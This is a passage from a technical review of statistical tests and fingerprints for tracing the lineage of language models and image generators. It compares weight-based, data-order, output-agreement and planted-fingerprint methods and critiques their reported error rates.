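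However, 99 shuffles can never give a p-value below 0.01. To pass the correction for 1,000 comparisons, the verifier would need 99,999 shuffles per model. A faster version computes the cosine between every unit of one model and every unit of the other, then finds the best one-to-one matching. It measures how closely that matching follows the actual order with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orderings and near 0 for unrelated ones. For independent models the matching is just a random ordering, so a formula gives the p-value without any shuffling. Fisher's method then combines the layers by adding the logarithms of their p-values. (The formula uses a standard approximation, so a value like 10⁻³⁰⁰ means "far beyond chance" and not a literal probability.)

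The test covered 21 models with the Llama-7B architecture, which form 210 pairs, 69 of them related. For every related pair, the combined p-value was below 2.2 × 10⁻³⁰⁸, about the smallest number that standard double-precision arithmetic can store at full precision. One of these pairs was Llama-2-7B and CodeLlama-7B, which HuRef's ICS had scored close to zero. A raw score can be that low and still be much higher than would be expected by chance. The next-word probabilities of Llama-2-7B, however, differed more from CodeLlama-7B's than from those of the first Llama, which was trained independently. The test also linked miqu-1-70b, the leaked Mistral model, to Meta's Llama-2-70B.

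### MATCH, the version for altered weights

An evader can defeat both versions by reordering the hidden units after fine-tuning, so that the suspect's unit 7, for example, no longer lines up with the parent's. Zhu and colleagues designed a statistic called MATCH for this case, which compares two matchings with each other and ignores the order of the units.

In most recent models, the feed-forward block has two input matrices, the gate G and the up-projection U. It computes D(σ(Gx) ⊙ Ux), where D is the output matrix and ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry. Row 7 of G and row 7 of U belong to the same unit, so an evader who moves one must move the other. The verifier runs text through both models and matches their units twice, once by gate activations and once by up-projection activations. If the evader moved unit 1 to position 3, unit 2 to position 1 and unit 3 to position 2, both matchings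 should recover the pattern (3, 1, 2). For independent models, the two matchings should be unrelated. MATCH applies the p-value formula to the correlation between them.

Only the tests that use the actual order have an exact guarantee. The support for MATCH is experimental. Because a unit's gate and up-projection rows train together, the two matchings might agree for a reason other than shared lineage, and no theorem rules this out. Across the 141 independent pairs among the 21 models, MATCH's values spread roughly evenly between 0 and 1, as p-values should. That is enough data to check a threshold of 1%, but even counting each of the 32 layers separately gives only about 4,500 values, too few to confirm that independent models would produce a value of 10⁻⁶⁰ as rarely as a true p-value would.

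MATCH can still detect a disguised copy. Zhu and colleagues rotated the hidden state of Llama-2-7B and changed its norm weights to compensate. On this copy, the faster exact test on the up-projection weights gave a p-value of 0.517, and HuRef's three invariant terms scored between 0.08 and 0.10, close to their scores for independent models. MATCH's p-value stayed below 2.2 × 10⁻³⁰⁸.

*Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction of LLM Weight Homology* (Zhang and Goldstein, 2025) proposes MDIR, a method that also computes p-values from weights. It reconstructs the correspondence between one pair of matrices at a time and uses large deviation theory, the mathematics of very rare events, to estimate the statistical significance of that correspondence. The verifier doesn't have to run either model.

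### Retrained and distilled layers

In their stress test, Zhu and colleagues replaced one feed-forward block of Vicuna-7B, a fine-tune of Llama-2-7B, with a randomly initialised block twice as wide. They trained only the new block, for 10,000 steps, to reproduce the old one's outputs on random inputs. They repeated this for each of the 32 blocks and compared every new block with Llama's original. The MATCH values ranged from 10⁻⁶¹⁴ to about 10⁻²⁶. The weakest result came from block 31, where the retraining largely failed and the final error was 2.3, compared with 0.012 or less for all the others.

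This result fits the null hypothesis badly. Each new block had its own random start, so taken alone it is independent by the definition above, yet MATCH flags it. A block that learns to copy another block's outputs in the same coordinates apparently ends up with similar units. MATCH can therefore detect imitation of a layer as well as copied weights. It may miss an ordinary student, which learns only from the teacher's final outputs and can develop different internal coordinates. The experiment also replaced one block at a time, so it provides little evidence of how MATCH would perform against an evader who replaces all 32.

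A verifier can use the same effect to test models without a gate matrix, such as GPT-2. The verifier trains a gated stand-in for each model's first feed-forward block and runs MATCH on the stand-ins.

| Pair | Relation | MATCH value |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 and GPT2_PMC | Related | 3.0 × 10⁻⁶¹ |
| GPT-2 and artgpt2tox | Related | 1.0 × 10⁻⁷⁵ |
| GPT-2 and DistilGPT2 | Related | 1.1 × 10⁻⁶³ |
| Llama-3.2-1B and Llama-3.2-3B | Related | 2.0 × 10⁻⁷⁰ |
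| First GPT and GPT-2 | Independent | 0.36 |
| First GPT and DistilGPT2 | Independent | 0.77 |
| First GPT and Llama-3.2-1B | Independent | 0.48 |

The gap is very large, but three independent pairs is a very small sample. The verifier uses distillation here as a way to measure, so the table doesn't show that MATCH detects distilled students. The DistilGPT2 result doesn't show this either, because Zhu and colleagues classify DistilGPT2 as dependent on GPT-2, and their definition of dependence requires more than training on another model's outputs.

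MATCH can also locate the shared parts of two models. Meta made Llama-3.2-3B by pruning Llama-3.1-8B. Comparing all 32 blocks of the larger model with all 28 of the smaller takes 896 tests, so a threshold of 0.0001 would give about 0.09 false matches by chance. MATCH paired all 28 blocks with blocks in the larger model, in the right order, and the blocks missing from the smaller model were 11, 17, 23 and 29. For the more heavily pruned Llama-3.2-1B, it matched 13 of 16 blocks.

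### The order of the training data

Developers usually make another random choice when they shuffle their training text. A model remembers text it saw recently slightly better than text it saw earlier, so its probabilities retain a faint trace of the order. Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, turn this trace into a test that doesn't need the suspect's weights. (A palimpsest is a reused parchment on which traces of older writing remain.)

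The accuser takes a large sample of its own training passages and obtains the probability that the suspect model assigns to each. It then computes the Spearman correlation between those probabilities and the passages' positions in its training order. If the accuser shuffled its training data randomly, an independent model's probabilities are unrelated to that order, even if the model trained on the same passages. The p-value is therefore valid whatever the data contain.

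The correlations are typically between 0.001 and 0.1, so the test needs many passages. For a small correlation r and n passages, the test statistic is roughly r√n. With r = 0.01, 10,000 passages give a statistic of 1 and a p-value of about 0.16, which is too weak to be useful. A million passages give a statistic of 10 and a p-value of about 10⁻²³. Some passages are easier to predict than others, so the accuser can also divide each probability by the one that an independent reference model assigns. This cut the number of queries needed about tenfold.

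Kuditipudi and colleagues tested fine-tunes of two model families, Pythia and OLMo, whose training order is public. Of 29 Pythia fine-tunes, 25 had p-values of 10⁻⁸ or less, and all 12 models in the OLMo group had p-values below 10⁻⁴. Some Pythia models trained on their data more than once, in a new order each time, so the researchers tested those against the full record of the training order and against each pass separately. Choosing the best of the three results requires multiplying its p-value by three.

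The four Pythia exceptions were all small models, and three of them had become much worse at predicting general text. Kuditipudi and colleagues conclude that evasion reduced these models' quality. That loss may not deter everyone. One of the three is a finance model, and its users may not care how well it predicts general text.

In more than a hundred comparisons of a model with a data order it had not trained on, the two lowest p-values were 0.014 and 0.016, about what chance would produce. The test also exposed a labelling error. The model published as pythia-2.8b-deduped had a p-value of 0.91 for the data order in its documentation and about 10⁻⁶⁰ for the order of a different version of the dataset.

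One practical obstacle is that few companies publish their training data, let alone its order. Kuditipudi and colleagues suggest disclosing only a part, such as the order of the Wikipedia articles. Another obstacle is that the suspect's API may return only text, in which case the accuser has to estimate the probabilities from sampled answers. The test still gave low p-values with these estimates.

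Working from text the suspect has already published, such as social media posts, is harder. One approach counts the phrases the text shares with each part of the training data and needs several hundred thousand tokens. Another retrains the last part of the accuser's model on reshuffled data and checks whether the text fits the original better than it fits the retrained copies. On very small models, 320 tokens were enough for a p-value below 0.001, but these p-values are approximate. The method also lost power once the suspect had fine-tuned on 1% as much text as the original training used.

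### Agreement with a parent and with controls

An accuser without training records can compare the models' outputs instead. Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (*Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, 2025) send random unfinished sentences to the suspect model, its claimed parent and a set of control models known not to be ancestors. They record how often the suspect produces the same next token as each of the other models. The null hypothesis is that the suspect matches the parent no more often than it matches a given control.

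Suppose the suspect agrees with the parent on 420 of 1,000 prompts and with one control on 350. A standard test for the difference between two proportions gives a p-value of about 0.00065. Ten controls give ten such p-values, to which Nikolić and colleagues apply the Holm–Bonferroni correction. They sort the p-values and compare the smallest with 0.05/10, the next with 0.05/9, and so on up to 0.05 for the largest. They declare a match only if all ten p-values meet their thresholds.

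On two collections of Hugging Face models, with 3,000 prompts per model, the test found 80–90% of the derived models (recall), and 90–95% of the matches it declared were correct (precision). The true parent was the most similar model in only 93% of cases in one collection and 89% in the other, which limits how much better any such test could do.

In the collection of smaller models, increasing the number of prompts from 500 to 2,000 raised recall from 56% to 77% but lowered precision from 95% to 92%. With enough prompts, the test detects any real difference in agreement, including one that comes from similar training data. A low p-value therefore rules out chance but does not establish descent.

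The choice of controls matters even more. With four randomly chosen controls, precision was 55% in the collection of general-purpose models and below 10% in the more varied collection. If the controls for a programming model are general chatbots, any other programming model will look like a relative. If a control descends from the parent, the test can miss a true match. Nikolić and colleagues acknowledge that no formula bounds these errors. The 5% error rate in their test accounts only for chance in which prompts were sampled, so it is not the test's false positive rate for lineage.

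### Sets of possible ancestors

A model can have several ancestors, such as a parent and a grandparent. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* therefore describes a method, MPS, that returns a set of candidates, which may be empty. MPS measures the distance between the suspect's answer and each candidate's answer on every prompt. The null hypothesis is that all candidates are equally distant on average. The verifier shuffles the distances among the candidates within each prompt 1,000 times, recalculating each time how far the nearest candidate stands out, to estimate what would happen by chance. If the actual nearest candidate stands out more than chance would explain, it joins the set. The procedure repeats with the remaining candidates until none passes this test.

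In one experiment, each suspect had two true ancestors among 50 candidates. The set MPS returned contained both 96% of the time and had 2.1 members on average. MPS also worked better with large pools than methods that test each candidate separately, which are subject to the many-comparisons problem. If each test has a 5% false positive rate, 50 independent tests on unrelated candidates will produce at least one false match 92% of the time.

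The guarantee is weaker than "provable" suggests. It limits the chance of missing a true ancestor, but a wrongly accused developer cares about the chance of a false inclusion. It also holds only as the number of prompts grows without limit. The experiments used 100,000 prompts, and coverage could fall short of the stated level with fewer. Most importantly, the proof redefines the true ancestors as the candidates with the smallest average distance from the suspect. This definition excludes a grandparent slightly further away than the parent and includes an unrelated model that happens to be nearest.

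The paper also proposes treating a high p-value as evidence that a model is not derived from any candidate. This is a mistake, because a test with too few prompts would also return high p-values for derived models. In the experiments, the p-value averaged more than 0.85 when the pool contained no ancestor. A p-value that behaved as the theorem describes would average about 0.5, so real pools of unrelated models don't fit the null hypothesis well.

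### Where the assumptions fail

Rejecting independence shows that two models are related, but not who copied whom. Two fine-tunes of the same public model share a starting point, so the weight tests flag them even though neither developer used the other's work. The data-order test also can't always single out the parent. Pythia models of different sizes saw the same data in the same order, so a match with that order identifies the family but not which model is the parent.

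Shared training data is the most common innocent reason for two models to resemble each other, and the exact tests handle it clearly better than comparisons of answers do. Zhu and colleagues trained two OLMo models on the same dataset with different random starts and data orders. After 100 million, 1 billion, 10 billion and 18 billion tokens, the MATCH values were 0.81, 0.44, 0.34 and 0.027. The researchers count this as a success, and one value as low as 0.027 among four is not very surprising. But that value would be a false match at the usual 5% threshold, and 18 billion tokens is a small fraction of a normal training run. A longer run would show whether the decline was a coincidence.

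When the suspect's developer alters the model, the exact tests keep their false positive guarantee but may no longer detect anything. The tests based on answers are more vulnerable, because whoever runs the suspect model can also change its replies. Nikolić and colleagues evaluate only developers who don't know how the test works. *Stemma*, a more recent test that needs only text from the suspect, also assumes that nobody has adapted the model or its interface to detect, filter or alter the answers to test queries.

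The exact tests also assume an honest accuser. An accuser who has the suspect's weights could reorder its own model's hidden units to line up with the suspect's, without changing what its model does. The test based on the actual order would falsely indicate that independent models are related. MATCH would not, because the reordering affects both of its matchings equally. To fool the data-order test, the accuser could sort its passages by the probabilities the suspect assigns them and claim it trained on them in that order. Records that predate the suspect's release would rule out both tricks.

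## Comparisons of released models with known ancestry

Many developers state on a model's page which earlier model they started from. Researchers can use these declarations to test lineage signals on released models. They collect parent-descendant pairs and pairs of models from unrelated developers, compute a weight or representation signal for every pair, and check whether the two groups score differently. This lets them study changes that few university laboratories could afford to make, such as training on trillions of extra tokens.

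The developers in these samples named the parent openly, so a high true positive rate shows that a signal survives ordinary development but does not show that it survives evasion. The false positive rate applies better to real disputes, because a wrongly accused developer also has no reason to evade detection. Both rates depend on developers having reported ancestry honestly. If a developer in the "independent" group had secretly copied another model in the sample, a correct match would be counted as a false positive.

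### Sixty descendants and twenty independent models

To test AWM, Zeng and colleagues collected 60 derived models, ten for each of six kinds of modification: fine-tuning, continued pretraining, pruning, reinforcement learning (further training that rewards good answers), multimodal extension (adding the ability to process images, video or sound) and upcycling. Upcycling turns an ordinary "dense" model into a mixture of experts, in which each layer has several feed-forward blocks and only some of them process a given token. For the independent group, the researchers took ten models with about 7 billion weights and ten with about 13 billion, and compared every pair within each size, for a total of 90 pairs.

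The table shows how many of the ten derived models each method detected at a 1% false positive rate. One percent of 90 pairs is less than one pair, so the threshold had to exceed the score of every independent pair. Every method uses the weights except REEF, which applies CKA to hidden states. The attention-statistics method is based on the standard deviations of the attention matrices.

| Modification | AWM | HuRef | Attention statistics | PCS | REEF |
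|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 10 | 10 | 10 | 5 | 10 |
| Reinforcement learning | 10 | 10 | 10 | 9 | 6 |
| Multimodal extension | 10 | 10 | 10 | 5 | 0 |
| Upcycling | 10 | 9 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Pruning | 10 | 8 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Continued pretraining | 10 | 5 | 3 | 6 | 2 |
| All 60 | 60 | 52 | 45 | 26 | 18 |

Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning barely disturb the better weight signals, but continued pretraining disturbs them much more. Alibaba made Qwen2.5-Coder by training Qwen2.5-7B on another 5.5 trillion tokens. HuRef's score for this pair was only 0.57 standard deviations from the average for independent pairs, while AWM's was 135 standard deviations away. But the amount of training doesn't predict the damage well. HuRef's score was 39.5 standard deviations away for CodeGemma-7B after 500 billion tokens, but only 9.4 for CodeLlama-7B after 520 billion.

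AWM's weakest result was for the heavily pruned Llama-3.2-1B, which Meta also trained on a larger Llama 3 model's output probabilities. Its score was 12 standard deviations above the average for independent pairs, but one standard deviation is only about 0.28 percentage points, so the score itself was about 3.8%. Most fine-tunes reach 99%, and the highest independent pair scored 1.5%. AWM scored the model above every independent pair, but a verifier who had chosen a 5% threshold would have missed it. By the same conversion, the next lowest scores were about 30% for Llama-3.2-3B and 38% for Qwen2.5-Coder.

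A perfect result on 150 pairs is also less certain than it looks. Finding no false matches in 90 separate trials would be compatible with an actual false positive rate of about 3%, and the 90 pairs of unrelated models are not separate trials, because each of the 20 models appears in nine pairs. Half of the 60 derived models descend from Llama 2. One label also looks wrong. The list of models gives Qwen2.5-7B as the base of a reasoning model with 1.5 billion weights, yet AWM's score for that pair works out to almost 100%, which is hard to believe for models of such different sizes.

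An accuser in the dispute over Huawei's Pangu model relied on the attention-statistics method. The method had the same AUC as HuRef, 0.957, but detected 45 derived models at the strict threshold, compared with HuRef's 52. Its scores for independent pairs vary widely. It separated all ten models trained by reinforcement learning from the independent pairs, but their scores averaged only about 1.5 standard deviations from the independent mean, even though these models are nearly identical to their parents. A high correlation in these statistics is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how high independent models of the same kind can score.

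### Fifty-six models and a fixed threshold

*From Representations to Computational Trajectories*, the study that introduced TrFP, uses a different sample, built from seven models: Falcon3-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B, OLMo-2-7B, Qwen3-1.7B and two sizes of Qwen2.5. Each comes in eight versions, including the base model, the developer's instruction-following version, fine-tunes, a merge, a distilled version and one compressed with GPTQ, a common quantization method. Comparing all 56 models with the 14 base and instruction-following versions gives 98 related pairs and 672 unrelated ones. The study classifies a pair as related if it scores at least 0.5, whichever method produced the score.

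| Method | Mean score, related | Mean score, unrelated | Related pairs flagged | Unrelated pairs cleared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TrFP | 0.887 | 0.248 | 100% | 100% |
| HuRef | 0.933 | 0.003 | 93.9% | 100% |
| PCS | 0.906 | 0.034 | 91.7% | 100% |
| AttnDiff | 0.988 | 0.751 | 100% | 28.6% |
| CREF | 0.898 | 0.692 | 100% | 2.1% |
| REEF | 0.889 | 0.728 | 100% | 0% |

The two weight signals missed some related pairs, six for HuRef and seven for PCS, but made no false matches. PCS's figures leave out the seven quantized models because it can't read GPTQ files. The three representation signals that use CKA made only false matches, and REEF matched every unrelated pair. TrFP, which measures how far the hidden state moves in each layer, made neither error, but its developers ran this test and none of the other comparisons covered here has repeated it. TrFP's scores fluctuated with 10 or 20 test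 texts and were stable with 100 to 200.

A second experiment in the same study follows Llama-2-7B through increasingly drastic changes.

| Descendant of Llama-2-7B | Change | PCS | HuRef | REEF | TrFP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 370 million tokens of training | 0.999 | 0.994 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Chinese-Llama-2-7B | 13 billion tokens | 0.928 | 0.463 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| CodeLlama-7B | 500 billion tokens | 0.533 | 0.018 | 0.995 | 0.999 |
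| Llemma-7B | 700 billion tokens | 0.508 | 0.016 | 0.998 | 1.000 |
| Sheared-Llama-2.7B | Structured pruning, then more training | 0.028 | 0.407 | 0.674 | 0.910 |
| Sheared-Llama-1.3B | Heavier pruning, then more training | 0.022 | 0.289 | 0.573 | 0.885 |

HuRef breaks down on CodeLlama because it compares products of matrices, which is also how it resists reordering. Training changes every matrix in a product, so the errors compound. PCS compares each weight with its old value, and about half of the original direction remained after 500 billion tokens. HuRef does better than PCS on Sheared-Llama, a pruned model. The pruning removed whole heads, units and coordinates, so positions in the smaller matrices no longer match those in the larger ones, and PCS falls to almost zero. The size of HuRef's products doesn't depend on the size of the model, so part of the match survives.

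A version of Sheared-Llama-2.7B fine-tuned on conversations scored as more similar to Llama-2-7B than the pruned model it came from was, on two tests. Its TrFP similarity was 0.9996, compared with 0.910 for the pruned model, and its REEF score was 0.999, compared with 0.674. Fine-tuning is unlikely to have restored what pruning removed, and the HuRef score barely changed, from 0.407 to 0.404. The increases therefore probably come from how the tests ran the model, not from its weights.

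Quantization did little harm to most signals. On three GPTQ models, TrFP scored between 0.83 and 0.92 and AttnDiff scored at least 0.98. HuRef scored 0.999 and 0.980 on two of them but 0.007 on the third, OLMo-2-7B. Rounding alone should not lower the score that much, but the verifier has to decode the file's packed weights before comparing them, and a decoding error could.

For merging, the study uses EvoLLM-JP-7B, which combines a Japanese language model with two mathematics models. Every method matched it to all three parents, with scores ranging from about 0.80 (TrFP) to 0.999 (PCS). However, all three parents are fine-tunes of Mistral-7B and closely resemble one another, so a Mistral fine-tune that wasn't part of the merge might well have scored just as high. Without that control, the result establishes that the merged model belongs to the Mistral family, but not which Mistral fine-tunes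 were merged.

### Why independent models look related

Some of the false matches come from how CKA is calculated. It compares two tables, one per model, of how similar each test sentence's activations are to every other sentence's. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* fills both activation matrices with independent random numbers, so the correct score is zero. With 200 samples and 8,192 dimensions, standard CKA gives 0.976.

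In a space with thousands of dimensions, random vectors are almost perpendicular. Each sample therefore resembles only itself, and both tables have large numbers on the diagonal and small ones elsewhere. CKA treats this shared diagonal as agreement. For random data with n samples and d dimensions in each model, the expected score is approximately

CKA ≈ d / (d + n),

which gives 8,192/8,392 = 0.976. To bring the score down to 0.1 by adding samples, a verifier would need about 74,000 of them. REEF uses 200. The corrected version of CKA ignores the diagonal and adjusts for what remains, and on the same random data it gives 0.001.

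In AWM, Zeng and colleagues found that fine-tuned models were on average 356 standard deviations from the independent pairs when measured with corrected CKA, but 18 when measured with the standard version.

Correcting CKA does not fix REEF, because unrelated models develop similar hidden states when trained. The TrFP researchers fed 200 questions from TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, to their seven base models and compared the hidden states with corrected CKA. No pair had a parent in common, yet the scores ran from 0.61 to 0.80, with an average of 0.69. Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, from different companies, scored 0.774. When the researchers replaced all the weights with random ones and repeated the test, the average fell to 0.46, so a good part of the similarity comes from the architecture and the questions, and the rest comes from training. Training probably adds similarity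 because developers use overlapping internet text and all train their models to predict the next word.

To test REEF itself, the researchers compared the base and instruction-following versions of the seven models at layer 18. Correcting CKA lowered the average score from 0.718 to 0.646 for unrelated pairs and from 0.843 to 0.801 for related pairs, but the two groups still overlapped. The base version of Qwen3-1.7B scored 0.685 with the unrelated Qwen2.5-7B and 0.674 with its own instruction-following version, so no threshold can classify both pairs correctly.

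### Conflicting results for the same methods

AttnDiff did poorly in the TrFP study but very well in its inventors' own tests. *ATTNDIFF* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives a model 60 pairs of sentences that differ in one word, such as "parallel lines never intersect" and "parallel lines always intersect". For every attention head, it makes a table of how strongly each token draws on each other token, subtracts one sentence's table from the other's, and keeps the three largest singular values of the difference. It then uses CKA to compare the results from two models.

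The subtraction removes attention patterns that depend on the prompt in general. Without it, CodeLlama-7B scored 0.51 with its parent Llama-2-7B, and Llemma-7B scored 0.29. With it, both scored about 0.99. The subtraction also lowered the average for eight unrelated models from 0.37 to 0.16, with none above 0.23. In the TrFP study, AttnDiff's average for unrelated pairs was 0.75.

The fixed threshold of 0.5 partly explains AttnDiff's poor results in the retest. Related pairs averaged 0.988, so a verifier could have set the threshold far higher and correctly identified more unrelated pairs. How many more is uncertain. The mean across all unrelated pairs was 0.751, and 28.6% of them scored below 0.5, so the other 71.4% must have averaged at least 0.85. The gap between related and unrelated pairs was therefore much narrower than AttnDiff's inventors found.

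The scores themselves also differed between studies, which the choice of threshold cannot explain. REEF is the clearest case, because both studies applied a threshold of 0.5 to it. Zhang and colleagues found that REEF flagged none of 33 unrelated models and 28 of 36 derived ones. In the TrFP study, it flagged every model. One team averaged REEF's score over all layers, and the other used layer 18. Zhang and colleagues' derived models all came from Llama-2-7B, released in 2023, while the TrFP study mostly used newer models, which may have converged further. In AWM's test, REEF's scores for independent pairs averaged between 0.42 and 0.47, but some exceeded 0.95.

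HuRef's score for Llama-2-7B and CodeLlama-7B also varies between studies. It was 0.02 in the TrFP study and 0.51 in the AttnDiff study, and figures in the AWM paper imply about 0.23. Direct cosine was 0.53 in both the TrFP and AttnDiff studies, so the weight files were evidently the same. HuRef leaves more choices to the tester, who must decide which tokens and layers to use and how to rescale the products. TrFP used only the last two layers. Others can't check a verifier's HuRef score unless the verifier reports these settings.

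Some of AttnDiff's published figures also conflict with one another. At a threshold of 0.9, the paper reports no false matches and an F1 score of 0.875. F1 combines the share of derived models that a test finds with the share of its matches that are right, so these figures imply that the test caught 28 of the 36 derived models. But all 36 score above 0.98 in the tables they come from, so the test should have caught them all. The paper's claim that unrelated models stay below 0.23 holds for the eight models above, but in the larger pool, eight of the 33 unrelated models scored over 0.25.

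A further conflict involves FuseLLM-7B, whose makers started from Llama-2-7B and trained it to match output probabilities from several models, including MPT-7B. Zhang and colleagues report a CKA score of 0.996 between FuseLLM and Llama-2 and 0.785 between FuseLLM and MPT, but elsewhere they give 0.219 for Llama-2 and MPT. CKA is the cosine of an angle, so these scores correspond to angles of about 5, 38 and 77 degrees. If FuseLLM and Llama-2 are 5 degrees apart, they can't be 38 and 77 degrees from MPT. If the angles of 5 and 77 degrees are right, FuseLLM and MPT can score at most 0.30. At least one figure must come from different test sentences, a different model or a mistake, so the apparent success in detecting MPT's influence is doubtful until someone repeats the measurement.

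### The refusal direction

Developers train most chat models to refuse harmful requests, and this training leaves a recognisable direction in the hidden state. In *A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models*, Xu and Sheng (2026) use that direction as a fingerprint. Despite the title, it is a representation signal, because it requires access to the hidden states. They run about 5,000 harmful and 5,000 harmless prompts through a model and average the last token's hidden state for each group. They subtract one average from the other to get a direction for each layer, then average these directions over the middle 90% of layers. They measure the similarity of two models as the cosine between their final vectors.

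They tested seven base models with between 2 and 70 billion weights, choosing descendants that Hugging Face users had liked most. Similarity to the parent depended on the modification:

| Modification | Range of similarity to the parent |
|---|---|
| Quantization | 0.97 to 0.99 |
| Adapters (small sets of added weights) | 0.80 to 0.96 |
| Fine-tuning | 0.68 to 0.93 |
| Merging | 0.67 to 0.79 |

Two released models from which users had removed the refusals still scored 0.47 and 0.50. A pruned model, SparseLlama, had a similarity of only about 0.3 to other members of the Llama 3.1 family, lower than the 0.53 to 0.63 for a model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. Pruning may not be the main reason, because SparseLlama probably had little refusal behaviour to inherit. It comes from the base version of Llama 3.1, which Meta had not yet trained to follow instructions or refuse requests.

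Eight independently trained models had cosines between −0.02 and 0.03. Chance would produce similar values, though Xu and Sheng take them as proof that the fingerprint is unique to each family. Independent models arrange the coordinates of their hidden states differently, and the cosine of two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically has a magnitude of about 1/64, or 0.016. Two models could refuse the same requests for the same reasons and still score near zero. This helps avoid false accusations, but simply reordering a derived model's hidden state would also bring its score near zero. REEF, by contrast, is unaffected by reordering but mistakes similar models for relatives.

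The method picked the right family for all 76 derived models in a larger test. The task was fairly easy, because there were only six candidate families and the right one was always among them. The size of the hidden state alone could distinguish several of them, since it is 2,048 numbers in Gemma-2B and 3,072 in Phi-3-mini. In a smaller test with 48 derived models, HuRef and REEF also scored 100%. REEF can score perfectly here and still fail to clear any unrelated pair, as it did in the TrFP study, because here it only has to give the true parent the highest score of the six. A verifier who does not know whether a parent is on the list needs a method that can reject all six. Xu and Sheng propose a threshold of 0.2 for this, which SparseLlama would pass by only about 0.1.

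### Merged and restyled image generators

Most of these tests treat ancestry as a yes-or-no question, though a merged model inherits different shares from different parents. *Fingerprints Run in the Family* (Chen, Tan and colleagues, 2026) measures such shares in image generators. Its method, LineagePrint, relies on a behavioural signal because it uses only the generated images. It passes a set of images through a neural network that other researchers trained to tell real images from generated ones. It then averages the network's internal features and keeps only the directions that best separate known generators.

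The researchers blended the weights of Stable Diffusion 1.5 with those of its fine-tune DreamShaper-8, then placed each blend on a scale from 0 for Stable Diffusion to 1 for DreamShaper. Blends that were 25%, 50% and 75% DreamShaper landed at 0.14, 0.29 and 0.47. The order is right, but the positions understate DreamShaper's share, and a verifier who read them as percentages would conclude that the 75% blend was about half DreamShaper. The blends kept Stable Diffusion's autoencoder, which includes the decoder that produces the final pixels, and this may have made the images more like Stable Diffusion's. In the Rio case, by contrast, comparing the weights directly revealed the 60/40 split.

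When Chen and colleagues ran Stable Diffusion 1.5 with the decoder from version 2.1, LineagePrint attributed all 24 sets of images to version 2.1, even though the components that determine the images' content still came from version 1.5. A signal that depends on one replaceable component can therefore identify where that component came from but not where the rest of the model did.

The kind of fine-tuning mattered even more. The researchers tested 72 sets of 16 images from each descendant. For eight lightly modified descendants, including four merges, LineagePrint identified the right base model for 551 of 576 sets. For five models that their makers had trained towards a distinct style, such as anime, it was right for 1 of 360. Those five models come from the bases their makers named, so a failure to match is weak evidence of independence. A shared architecture did not create a false match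 in the one case the researchers tested. Playground v2 has the same architecture as Stable Diffusion XL, but its developers trained it from scratch, and its fingerprint was as far from the Stable Diffusion XL family as from the older Stable Diffusion families.

LineagePrint also shows that a threshold can fail when the calibration images are prepared differently from the images under test. The method flags sets of images from unknown generators. The researchers score sets from known generators and place the threshold so that at most 5% of such sets should raise a false alarm. The false alarm rate was 2% when the calibration images had gone through the same compression and resizing as the images under test, but 35% when the researchers calibrated on unprocessed images from the same generators. The TrFP study applied a threshold of 0.5, taken from earlier work, to six methods with quite different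 scales, so its error rates reflect that cutoff as much as the signals themselves.

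## Laboratory tests of planted fingerprints and query-based signals

Researchers can't easily test a planted fingerprint on released models, because they would need public descendants of a model that carries it, so they create the descendants themselves. They plant a fingerprint in an open model, usually one with 7 or 8 billion weights, and check that it works. Then they fine-tune, merge, prune or quantize the model and ask the secret queries again. Most papers report a "fingerprint success rate", which is the share of queries that still work.

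With this design, researchers know each model's ancestry for certain and can change one thing at a time. But they choose how severe each change is, and they have usually invented one of the methods they are testing.

### How owners plant a fingerprint

The simplest way to plant a fingerprint is to train the model on secret queries and fixed answers until it memorises them. Later papers often use three methods of this kind for comparison. Instructional Fingerprinting uses eight queries made of rare or scrambled characters, usually inside a short dialogue. UTF uses tokens so rare in the training data that the model has learned almost nothing about them. Chain&Hash uses ordinary questions and a cryptographic hash that selects an unrelated answer to each. The hash also helps protect against false claims of ownership.

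Scrambled queries are easy to spot because they have high perplexity, meaning that a language model predicts their text poorly. *EverTracer* (Xu, Han and Xing, 2025) reports perplexities of 1,048 for Instructional Fingerprinting's queries, 86 for Chain&Hash's and 48 for ordinary instructions, all measured with one Llama 3 model. Whoever runs the suspect model could refuse to answer queries with very high perplexity.

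An owner can also edit the weights directly. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *FPEdit*, make a model answer the phrase "MODEL OWNER" with "MICROSOFT", for example. Their method changes the output matrix W of the feed-forward block in several layers. When the model reads the secret phrase, the block computes a list of activations k, written here as a column, and outputs Wk. The owner first finds an output v* that would lead the model to the secret answer, then looks for a change Δ that brings (W + Δ)k close to v*. For a single fingerprint, their formula reduces to

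Δ = (v* − Wk)(Pk)ᵀ / (1 + ‖Pk‖²).

The projection P removes every direction that activations from ordinary text use. If u is such an activation, then Pu = 0, so Δu = 0 and the block's output for ordinary text stays the same. In practice this is approximate, because the owner has to estimate those directions from a sample. For the secret phrase, the edit closes a fraction ‖Pk‖²/(1 + ‖Pk‖²) of the gap between Wk and v*, or 90% if ‖Pk‖² is 9. Planting ten such pairs in Llama-2-7B took less than two minutes on one GPU. But the method needs natural phrases. With scrambled queries, it succeeded only 7% of the time, even before anyone modified the model.

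Li, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *From Construction to Injection*, propose a variant, MCEdit, that accepts any of five answers to each query. It also aims to make each accepted answer score higher than the best-scoring alternative by a set margin. The queries mix languages. One consists of the Chinese word for "unique" and the Russian word for "identifier", and its accepted answers are the names of five models. One version of MCEdit edits the weights much as FPEdit does, and the other trains a second network to compute the edits.

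The mixed languages are meant to keep users from triggering the secret answer by accident, which could reveal the fingerprint. Wang and colleagues found that none of 1,000 ordinary instructions triggered their fingerprints, which use English phrases. But when Li and colleagues added such a phrase in capitals to the end of an ordinary sentence, the model gave the secret answer 59% of the time.

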